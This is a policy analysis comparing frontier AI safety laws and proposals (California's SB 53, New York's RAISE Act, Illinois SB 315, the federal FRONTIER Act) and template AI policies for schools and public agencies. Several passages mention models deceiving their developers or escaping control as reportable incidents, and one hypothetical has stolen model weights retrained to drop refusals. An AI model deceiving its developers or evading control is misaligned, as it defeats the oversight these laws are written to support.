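The two texts are most alike in their basic mechanism. Under both, a company writes and publishes its own framework and faces legal trouble if it lies about following it. Both also require a public document about each major model and exempt smaller developers.

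The similar revenue cutoffs could be another sign of borrowing, but the Assembly committee may have arrived at its figure independently. Anthropic suggested a cutoff of around $100 million on 7 July, and the committee added one of exactly $100 million nine days later. However, SB 1047 had already used $100 million as a minimum training cost, and the committee wanted a revenue test for its own reason, to spare startups. The final cutoff of $500 million is further from Anthropic's example and covers fewer companies.

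SB 53 also lacks Anthropic's alternative test based on spending. A new company that spent $2 billion a year on research and earned only $50 million would probably count as a major developer under Anthropic's example, but SB 53 would not require it to publish a framework, however powerful its models were. If it trained a model above the computing threshold, it would still have to publish the shorter transparency report and report critical incidents.

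SB 53 is stronger than Anthropic's proposal on self-certification. Anthropic wanted companies to declare that they were following their frameworks, which would make a false declaration illegal. Under SB 53, any departure from the framework is a violation, even if the company is open about it.

The law adds most on subjects that Anthropic's main points don't cover. A developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services if, for example, it loses control of a model and somebody is hurt. It must also send the office regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses only internally. These summaries matter because a company may rely on its most capable model for months before the public hears of it.

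The whistleblower rules are more detailed than Anthropic's, but they protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. If such an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer in another department who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

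Neither text sets a minimum level of safety. A company has to explain how it decides that a model is safe enough to release, but no official can reject the explanation or stop the release.

### Nine texts with much in common

CSIS compared Anthropic's proposal with eight other texts: the Seoul commitments, the EU code's safety chapter, SB 1047, SB 53 and four bills from other states, two of which had become law by June 2026. It chose Anthropic's text over other companies' policies because Anthropic wrote it specifically to influence legislators. All nine texts call for writing a safety framework, publishing it in some form, and assessing and reducing risk.

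The texts differ more in what they cover. The American bills deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI systems, and most now add loss of control. They cover only disasters that cause dozens of deaths or around a billion dollars in damage. The EU code also covers threats to fundamental rights, and its incident rules can apply to a single death. CSIS found measures to protect model weights in every text except Anthropic's, and considered the omission surprising given how valuable the weights are to the company.

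Only SB 1047 would have required a way to shut down a model. Drafts of SB 53 and New York's law required outside audits, but the final versions did not, while Illinois kept the requirement. This fits the view that legislators enacted what industry would accept, but it may also show how hard such duties are to define. A shutdown rule, for example, is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download and run.

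CSIS describes the texts as evolving together, because many of the same people worked on them, and does not think that any one government or company exported its rules to the rest. Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 before helping to write the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the code's transparency group and a co-author of the California expert report. Many of the same campaign groups, some with the same funders, and the same few companies took part in both the EU and California. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023.

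Because the nine texts involved so many of the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence of a good rule than agreement among nine independent authors would be. CSIS notes that people from the Global South had almost no part in the process.

CSIS probably understates the reach of SB 53. Using public estimates of computing power, it counted only three models above the law's threshold in May 2026, all from OpenAI and xAI. But Anthropic has published a compliance document for the law and describes itself as a developer the law covers. Outside estimates can miss models because companies often keep their training figures secret.

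### When a company rewrites its own rule

The main weakness of SB 53 is that companies write the frameworks that bind them and can also change them. After a "material modification", the developer has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently relax a safeguard on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 5 March and justify the change on 30 March. An attentive reader might notice signs of the change earlier, in the transparency report due on 5 March.

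Anthropic made such a change on 24 February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. That commitment applied whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its most demanding safety standards into its recommendations for the industry and wrote that it could not commit to following them alone.

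Anthropic's reason was that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the latest models. The argument is reasonable, but any company could use it to weaken almost any promise. Anthropic kept a narrower version of the old commitment. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

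If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework under SB 53, the company would have had to publish the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic's own policy sets a stricter deadline, requiring it to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic (2026) linked to its reasons in the entry for that day in its public log of changes. SB 53 would therefore have allowed the change without requiring Anthropic to disclose anything more about it.

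The 30-day rule probably did not apply, because shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI similarly separated its Preparedness Framework from its governance document in May 2026. This lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document from its enforceable ones.

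SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing such risks, so the attorney general could argue that the policy counts as one. Anthropic's explicit statement that it deals with SB 53 elsewhere would weaken this argument.

In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to protect against. Previously, it had excluded only those working under the influence of a state. SB 53 does not define a "material" modification, so a company would be the first to judge whether a small change like this needs a justification.

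The year before, Anthropic had completed a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months, arguing that hurried tests would be worse. Under SB 53, a company that misses a deadline in its safety framework could be in violation, but it could lawfully extend the deadline in advance. A cautious company lawyer would therefore recommend the longer deadline from the start. Because the law penalizes companies for breaking their commitments without requiring any particular ones, they have some reason to commit to less.

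### What a company can no longer do quietly

Anthropic replies to such criticism that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when models become more capable or competition intensifies. The law does prevent them from quietly abandoning disclosure, of both frameworks and system cards. A large developer in California must now have a framework, follow the current version, review it every year and publish any material change. People who work on these risks at the company are legally protected if they report a violation.

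The law also applies to companies that never wanted a framework. A new developer that crosses the thresholds has to explain how it tests for catastrophic risks, how it protects its model weights and how it involves outsiders. If it doesn't involve outsiders, it has to say so. Competitors, journalists and customers can then compare companies' answers. A thin framework may embarrass a company more than having no framework did when they were optional.

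How much this matters depends on whether anyone reacts when a company weakens its framework. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A company that follows its weakened framework commits no violation, so most of the pressure to keep a stronger one has to come from outside the law.

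GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, gives a mixed view of the 2026 rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It values the new risk reports, though they still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and thinks honesty about limits is better than a commitment the company would not keep. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, which they could do openly under SB 53.

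### How outsiders grade the companies

CSIS cites two ratings that suggest many companies are doing too little, whatever they promise in their documents. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, graded the largest developers in its 2025 AI Safety Index. It judged the industry "fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals" and found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave Anthropic a B-minus and the other leading developers a C or worse for how well they had kept the Seoul commitments.

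Both groups of graders chose their own criteria and want companies to do more. They also rely heavily on published information, so a company that tests thoroughly but discloses little may score badly. The safety index predates the latest versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Even so, the Midas grades are directly relevant to SB 53, because companies had helped shape the Seoul commitments and most still seem to have fallen well short of them. A law that makes companies keep such commitments could improve practice without adding new standards.

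### Borrowing in the other direction

Anthropic has since asked for tougher rules than California's. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a proposal that would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and tie penalties to a company's worldwide revenue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would include testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

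Some of the wording in Anthropic's newer proposals comes from California's SB 53. In one proposal, Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident includes a model deceiving its developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased Catastrophic Risk". SB 53 contains almost the same clause, and the bill had an earlier version of it by July 2025. Without the dates, a researcher comparing the two texts might wrongly conclude that California had copied Anthropic.

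The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

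## How one state's AI law was copied into the next

New York's legislature passed its own law for frontier developers in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. By the following March, New York had replaced most of that law with California's text.

### The bill New York passed

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It required large developers to publish a safety protocol and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The law applied to companies that had spent heavily on computing power, so it could cover a start-up with rich investors and few customers.

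According to San Francisco Public Press, 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received about the bill supported it, and polls put public support at 84%. But a New York governor can wait until the end of the year to sign or veto a bill, and can sign on condition that the sponsors pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in the next session. The public doesn't see the negotiations over these changes.

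Opponents therefore had six months to try to influence Governor Kathy Hochul. Leading the Future, a political fund, had more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders. It ran advertisements against Bores, who was by then running for Congress. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent over $100,000 on online ads and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs.

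Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. Bores co-hosted a dinner in October that brought in nearly $250,000, much of it from AI experts and engineers. Hochul later went to San Francisco to raise funds with the help of Ron Conway, a main backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC. None of this proves what persuaded the governor, but Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that AI companies had been asking for a law closer to SB 53, and she proposed one.

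### The governor's draft

In early December, Hochul sent the bill back with its entire text replaced by nearly verbatim language from SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* describes the draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which legislative leaders at first refused. Samuels argued that if New York matched California, "we've just created a national standard". Bores and Gounardes wanted other states to treat California's law as a minimum and build on it.

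The draft shifted the burden of persuasion from opponents to sponsors. In June, opponents of the ban on unsafe models had to persuade the legislature to remove it, but in December the sponsors had to bargain for every sentence they wanted to add to California's text. The likely alternative was a veto.

They won several changes before Hochul signed on 19 December. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* reports that companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that a reasonable belief that one had occurred would be enough to start the 72 hours. Developers would have to explain in "detail" how they "handle" risks, while SB 53 uses the word "approach". New York would also create an office to oversee the law.

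The sponsors gave up the ban on unsafe models and the test based on computing costs. On 8 January 2026, they introduced the agreed amendment, which at 455 lines was more than twice as long as the law it replaced. Hochul signed it on 27 March. The table draws on a comparison by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

| Subject | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
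|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing power | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Release banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
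| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Public report on each new model | None | Required | Required |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | Every three months | Every three months |
| Statement of who owns the company | None | At least every two years | None |

Cooley adds that the amendment removed the requirement for a yearly outside audit and protections for whistleblowers. San Francisco Public Press, Route Fifty and Axios list neither among the lost provisions, so both may come from an earlier version of the bill.

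The copying also gave New York some duties that its own bill had lacked, including the public report on each new model and the quarterly summaries. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. The new office within the state's financial regulator can write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York may be able to correct some weaknesses in the borrowed text without another vote. California gave no agency a comparable power.

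San Francisco Public Press found that the industry-friendly provisions New York took from SB 53 matched the original by about 95%. That figure covers only the copied provisions, and the overlap for the whole act would be lower. The remaining 5% can still matter, because changing "15 days" to "72 hours" alters two words but cuts the deadline by four-fifths.

Governor Hochul's office copied a public statute, California's SB 53, and no evidence has emerged that a company wrote the New York draft. But companies had already influenced the wording, because California legislators had weakened SB 53 in response to opposition before Hochul's office copied it. It is still unknown who asked for which cuts. San Francisco Public Press requested the correspondence, but the bill's author did not respond and legislative officials refused, citing an exemption in California's open records law.

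### A stolen model under the old and new wording

Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights on 1 March 2027 and the developer discovers the theft the next day. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. On 20 June, a buyer of the stolen copy uses it to plan a poisoning that puts three people in hospital. The police tell the developer on 1 July.

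Under the original RAISE Act, the developer would have had to report the theft itself to the state by 5 March. The amended act treats a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the developer would have until 4 July, 72 hours after learning about the victims. In California, it would have until 16 July.

The short deadline that the sponsors kept makes the report due 12 days earlier. The definition they gave up would have made it due four months earlier, in time for officials to warn other developers or look for the thief. New York replaced that definition with 12 lines copied from California's law, and under those lines the report might never be due if the police never connected the poisoning with the stolen model.

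San Francisco Public Press notes that companies must still report in advance if an incident poses a catastrophic risk. That exception would apply to the developer in the example only if it foresaw on 2 March that the theft could lead to dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Requiring actual harm does spare regulators many reports about trivial breaches, but the theft of a frontier model is not trivial. Gounardes's office said it had written the original clause "to close a loophole".

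### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from the states

OpenAI calls its approach to state law "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief of global affairs, Lehane (2026), writes that a national law would be best, but that states can create a de facto national standard in the meantime by passing laws that "mirror one another". He says these laws should all include a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

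Lehane warns that without discipline, extra provisions will produce a patchwork of laws that regulators struggle to enforce. He also wants states to leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have access to classified information. This division is reasonable, since few states could test whether a model could help design a weapon. His concern that start-ups would have to divert money from safety to compliance is less convincing, because most of the duties in these laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

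The bills Anthropic has supported reflect an approach in which each state starts from the last law and adds requirements. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53 and then endorsed it. In April 2026 it backed a more demanding bill in Illinois, SB 3261, which would require a public plan for protecting children as well as one for catastrophic risks. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that the bill would also make developers hire an outside auditor to check compliance with their plans.

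Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. OpenAI would save money if it could prepare the same set of documents for every state, and a fixed text would protect it from stricter laws. Anthropic already publishes detailed risk reports, so laws that require similar work may cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic.

### Two bills in Illinois

In spring 2026 the companies took opposite sides on another Illinois bill, SB 3444. It would have protected frontier developers from liability if their models caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have covered cases in which someone used a model to help make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It would have applied only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

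OpenAI supported the bill, telling Wired that the bill's approach reduced serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) interviewed two law professors who also criticized the bill. Anat Lior explained that when an activity is highly dangerous, the law usually holds a company responsible regardless of its state of mind. Gabriel Weil thought near-total protection was far too much to give in exchange for a safety plan, which the bill had no means of enforcing.

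SB 3444 defined a catastrophe almost exactly as New York's original RAISE Act had defined critical harm. The RAISE Act used the definition to identify harms that developers had to prevent, while SB 3444 used it to identify harms they would not have to pay for. Under SB 3444, the shield could have covered a developer whose model injured 100 people, but a developer whose model injured 99 would still have been open to ordinary lawsuits.

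Experts told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Illinois adopted a different bill, SB 315, as its frontier law that summer. The three elements Lehane listed in July do not include a limit on liability.

Illinois's SB 315 combines features of the two earlier state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its whistleblower protections are similar to California's, and its 72-hour deadline, ownership filings and $3 million maximum penalty for repeat violations are also in New York's law. Illinois added independent audits, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state to require them every year, starting in 2028.

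Illinois's law includes audits, which California's does not. OpenAI's Lehane praised Illinois for adding independent verification and included audits among the elements that other states should adopt. Reverse federalism can therefore accommodate a stricter law, at least once a large state has passed one.

SB 315 fits Anthropic's approach better, since the bill Anthropic backed in April also required an outside auditor. This does not show that Anthropic was responsible for the audits in SB 315, because SB 1047 had already included audits in 2024, and a Michigan bill included them too.

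### Massachusetts and the other copies

The closest copy of California's law is a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, which reproduces its text. The bill was still a proposal in early 2026, when Botero and Zweifel-Keegan surveyed that year's legislative sessions. They call this spread of California's rules a "Sacramento effect", but found that most of the other frontier bills added something of their own. For example, bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah included plans for protecting children. Two Illinois bills would have exempted information about safety incidents from public records requests.

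S. 2630 would suit OpenAI's strategy as it stood in 2025. By July 2026, a straight copy of SB 53 lacked independent audits, one of Lehane's three elements. If Massachusetts passed the bill unchanged, developers would also have 15 days to report an incident there, but only three days to report the same incident to New York and Illinois. Anthropic's approach would favour copying Illinois instead. Mirroring works only if everyone agrees which version to copy, but the oldest text is often the easiest to find.

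New York's discarded draft of the RAISE Act has had some influence too. Michigan's HB 4668 is closer to that draft than to the version Hochul signed, and it also provides for an outside auditor.

### The text reaches Congress

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules. As Lehane summarises it, the federal government would lead testing of the most advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department. Developers would face independent audits, incident reporting, security standards and whistleblower protections.

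Much of this was also in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. Lehane called the draft a productive step and said OpenAI had held constructive talks with many congressional leaders. The similarities are weak evidence that OpenAI shaped the draft, because both documents drew on the same state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said in a question-and-answer sheet that the draft would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

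The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft closely followed these laws on safety frameworks, transparency reports and the definition of catastrophic risk. For incident reports, the draft used California's 15-day deadline rather than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois had chosen, but it dropped the requirement of actual harm. Under the draft, the developer in the stolen-weights example would have had to report the theft by 17 March.

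Obernolte and Trahan revised the part of the draft on frontier models over seven weeks and introduced it on 23 July as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill still contains recognisable pieces of SB 53, including the 30-day deadline for justifying a change to a safety framework and the clause on models that deceive their developers. It also lists unauthorised access to model weights as an incident, even if no one is hurt.

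Other parts go well beyond any of the state laws:

- A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
- Large developers would need a yearly audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
- The secretary of commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying.

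The bill counts a developer as large if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Unlike the revenue test in SB 53, this test would include a heavily funded start-up with modest sales. The new official could raise these thresholds, and the one for computing power, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

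The *FRONTIER Act* was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, 2026). By 17 September, no AI bill had gone from committee to the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws. They had not published a text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

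### How a minimum could become a maximum

If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and did nothing else, New York could keep its 72-hour rule, and the federal deadline would be a minimum standard. If Congress also preempted, or overrode, state law, 15 days would be the only deadline in the country. New York could not shorten it, even if a later accident showed that 15 days was too long.

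Congress has been wary of blocking state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft would have blocked only state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, and only for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned the current floor "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

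The FRONTIER Act narrows the ban on state laws to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases. But the clause has no expiry date, so it could last much longer than the June version.

Its wording is also unclear. States could not "adopt or enforce" any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas. A state might argue that a duty it enacted in 2025 is not new. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) suggests otherwise, listing SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. Even if the states' reading prevailed, they could keep their present rules but not improve them.

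The case for accepting such a limit is that the federal rules would be stricter than state rules in most respects and would protect people in all fifty states. The Commerce Department would review the minimum requirements every year, so they could become stricter. An administration that disliked regulation could also weaken them, and states would then be unable to make up for it with their own rules.

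Advocacy groups disagree about this bargain. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer rights group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption clause and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. California's whistleblower rules would probably stay in force, because they fall outside the three blocked subjects.

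Reverse federalism makes preemption more likely. Lehane argues that Congress will find it easier to adopt a single national system because large states have already passed similar laws. Each state that copies an existing text strengthens that argument. Copying can also carry one legislature's choices into later texts elsewhere. The June draft, for example, included California's 15-day deadline, even though the two states that had legislated after California had both chosen 72 hours.

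## Ready-made AI policies for schools, employers and public agencies

A school board or town manager can adopt a ready-made AI policy without asking a legislature. They fill in a template and approve it at an ordinary meeting, and staff then have to follow it.

Many schools, employers and public agencies would struggle to write their own AI policies. Gallup surveys cited in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of American school educators used AI for their work in 2026, but only 18% had received formal guidance from administrators. Cities have similar trouble. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on interviews with employees of seven local governments, including a procurement specialist who said, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI."

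The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) is a template designed for agencies to adapt, with "[Agency]" wherever a name should go. In slides from August 2025, the coalition advises each agency to appoint an "AI Expert" from its existing staff, who needs no prior knowledge of AI (GovAI Coalition, 2025).

An organization that adopts a ready-made policy enforces it through ordinary management. TeachAI's *Sample Guidance* for schools states that teachers will not use software that claims to detect AI-written work. In a district that adopts this rule, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can't run the essay through a detector, even though no law forbids it. Procurement forms affect sellers, because a company that leaves one blank may lose the sale. Contract clauses are the strongest of the three, because a buyer can sue a supplier for breaking one.

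### TeachAI's toolkit for schools

Axios' *Code.org leads "TeachAI" push* (2023) reported that Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science teaching, provided the first money for TeachAI. Code.org also staffs and runs the project. Its *Supporters* page credits Amazon and Microsoft with giving more than $30 million each over the years, and Google and Facebook with more than $10 million each. Those gifts went to Code.org as a whole, so they do not show that any company paid for the school guidance.

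TeachAI launched an AI guidance toolkit for schools in October 2023. *Schools Now Have Access to AI Guidance Toolkit* (TeachAI, 2023) lists Code.org and four education organisations as the toolkit's co-authors, and policymakers, teachers and leading technology organisations as its reviewers. TeachAI lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its advisers, but also two large teachers' unions and 38 state education departments.

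Memon and colleagues provide the best evidence of TeachAI's influence on state guidance. They collected AI guidance for schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico, 1,539 pages in all, and found that 28 of the 36 documents cited TeachAI. Only two sources, a federal student privacy law and the US Department of Education, were cited as widely. A single link in a reading list counted as a citation, so the figure doesn't show how many states adopted TeachAI's text.

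Memon and colleagues found that Wyoming's guidance used TeachAI's template word for word and that West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Across all the documents, they found 6,239 ten-word phrases shared with TeachAI's guidance and 88 nearly identical sentences. The phrase count makes the copying look more extensive than it was, because a single copied sentence of 30 words contains 21 overlapping ten-word phrases. The 88 sentences are also a small part of the documents' 1,539 pages, so heavy copying was probably limited to a few states.

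Some borrowing is easy to spot without software. Delaware's guidance warns about students using AI to "manipulate media in order to impersonate others", and TeachAI's sample has the same phrase without "in order".

Similar wording alone does not prove borrowing, so *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) also calls for evidence of a relationship, such as technical assistance or shared professional networks. For TeachAI, that evidence is strong. Many states cite it, and the education departments of Wyoming, West Virginia and Utah sit on its advisory committee. These departments may therefore have copied a text they had advised on.

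Other outsiders had less opportunity to shape the guidance. Of the 22 documents that credited contributors, 21 cited a nonprofit but only seven named one as a contributor. An organisation can still influence guidance without helping to draft it if a state copies its text. Students helped in five states, and no state named a parent as a contributor.

The sample includes safeguards. It forbids using AI to monitor teachers, instructs staff to check everything a chatbot produces, and requires schools to give every student access to AI if an assignment allows it. But almost all of its duties fall on schools. For example, they must evaluate AI tools for "the diversity of their training data", although the sample gives them no contract clause requiring a company to provide that information.

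### The GovAI Coalition's documents for public agencies

The city of San José started the GovAI Coalition (unrelated to the research group GovAI) in November 2023, after companies hesitated to explain how their products used data. Staff in other governments had the same complaint, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, and about 50 agencies came to the first meeting. Four months later the coalition published an AI policy, a manual, a plan for handling incidents, a questionnaire for vendors and a contract addendum.

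Public employees wrote these documents, many working outside their normal hours, and a five-person team at San José coordinated the work. Companies could attend some working group meetings but could not vote or join the board. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) says the templates follow federal guidance, including the risk framework from the standards agency NIST.

Even so, one of the main documents, the GovAI Coalition's questionnaire, drew on industry work. An early version, titled *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, credited IBM Research's FactSheets as its inspiration. The version titled *FactSheet for AI Systems* has no such credit. Government buyers took a form that IBM researchers had proposed for voluntary use and made it a condition of sale.

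Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the coalition is using a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation to become an independent nonprofit, and plans to raise money from events, training and private sponsors. If AI vendors become sponsors, the coalition will depend partly on money from the companies it is supposed to scrutinize with its questionnaire.

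By 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies. Membership is a poor measure of adoption, because an agency can join just to listen. The coalition's goal was for 100 agencies to adopt policies or practices based on the templates by March 2025. In slides from that August, it reported that members had adopted such policies or practices, but not how many had. It also reported more than 50 completed FactSheets, compared with a target of 200 by March.

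The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) of Dripping Springs, Texas, states that it follows the coalition's model. Its appendices list permitted and prohibited platforms and provide an approval request form. Most of the seven local governments in the 2024 interviews planned instead to pick out the items they considered most important. Those interviews covered too few places to show whether small bodies copy more than large ones, though that seems likely.

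### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission created model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI from outside suppliers. Groups from Living-in.EU, a network of European cities and regions, worked on the 2023 version with a Commission department and a community of large public buyers, according to the network's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses*. Because this was public work, taxpayers presumably paid for most of it.

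The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) covers systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Under the clauses, suppliers have to manage risks, maintain technical documentation and allow for human oversight. These duties derive from the Act, but a buyer that puts them in a contract can enforce them directly instead of waiting for a regulator.

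With a lighter version of the clauses for other systems, a city can contractually require suppliers of low-risk systems to meet duties that the Act does not impose on them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*, these duties include documentation, user instructions, logging and record-keeping.

Both versions are voluntary, and nobody appears to have published a count of the public bodies that use them. No study seems to have traced the clauses into signed contracts, as Memon and colleagues did for school guidance. Such a count should be possible, since *Artificial Intelligence*, a page in Law Insider's contract database, lists ten agreements containing one American state's clause on disclosing AI.

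A buyer without a lawyer may also find the clauses hard to use. They are not a complete contract, and Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the official commentary gives little help with fitting them into one. datenrecht's *Take-Aways (AI)* notes that the clauses leave out duties under other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation. The Commission's disclaimer places full responsibility on whoever uses the document.

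### The clauses side by side

| Subject | TeachAI sample | GovAI Coalition documents | EU clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor disclosure | Tools must explain whether and how they use personal information | Vendor fills in a FactSheet on training data, tests, bias and limits, and keeps it current | Supplier provides technical documentation and instructions |
| Audit | School reviews its own use of AI | Addendum includes a provision on auditing the vendor | Supplier keeps logs and records that an auditor could use |
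| Data use | No personal data in tools without an approved privacy agreement | Contract terms left to a separate privacy addendum | Data governance duties from the AI Act, but not data protection law |
| Liability | Not covered | Not among the provisions the coalition lists | Buyer must fit the clauses into a full contract |

The coalition asks vendors for the most information before a sale. Its FactSheet asks whether the vendor obtained all its training data legally, under what conditions the system performs badly, and whether anyone independent has studied its bias. But it doesn't directly ask whether the vendor will train its models on the agency's data. The closest question is whether staff corrections feed back into the system. An agency that relied only on the FactSheet could miss this issue, which was among the hardest for city employees to get answers about.

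None of the three templates does much to settle who pays when something goes wrong. A procurement specialist in the 2024 interviews described having to negotiate whether a vendor would cover the city if someone sued the city for bias. A small town that has adopted all of the coalition's templates would still need to negotiate this, probably with a company that has its own lawyers.

### When the vendor's terms apply

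*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* describes standard agreements that vendors write for government customers. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. All seven local governments in the study had their own standard agreements for buying technology, but these often didn't apply. In many cities, employees could get cheap or free tools without going through the procurement office and accept the vendor's terms unchanged. Departments also joined contracts that other governments had negotiated, often without adding any terms on AI.

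Buyers may receive even a government form from the seller. Contracts Finder's *Monitor Space Hazards Cloud Hosting Service*, a British contract for ordinary cloud hosting, tells anyone with questions about the form to email Amazon. Just below that, it warns buyers not to accept a supplier's pre-filled version without checking it carefully.

City employees reported that some vendors wouldn't say whether they trained on city data, and that others refused to let cities opt out. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, has drafted stricter terms. GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would forbid contractors to use government data to train or improve AI models, or to inform their own marketing.

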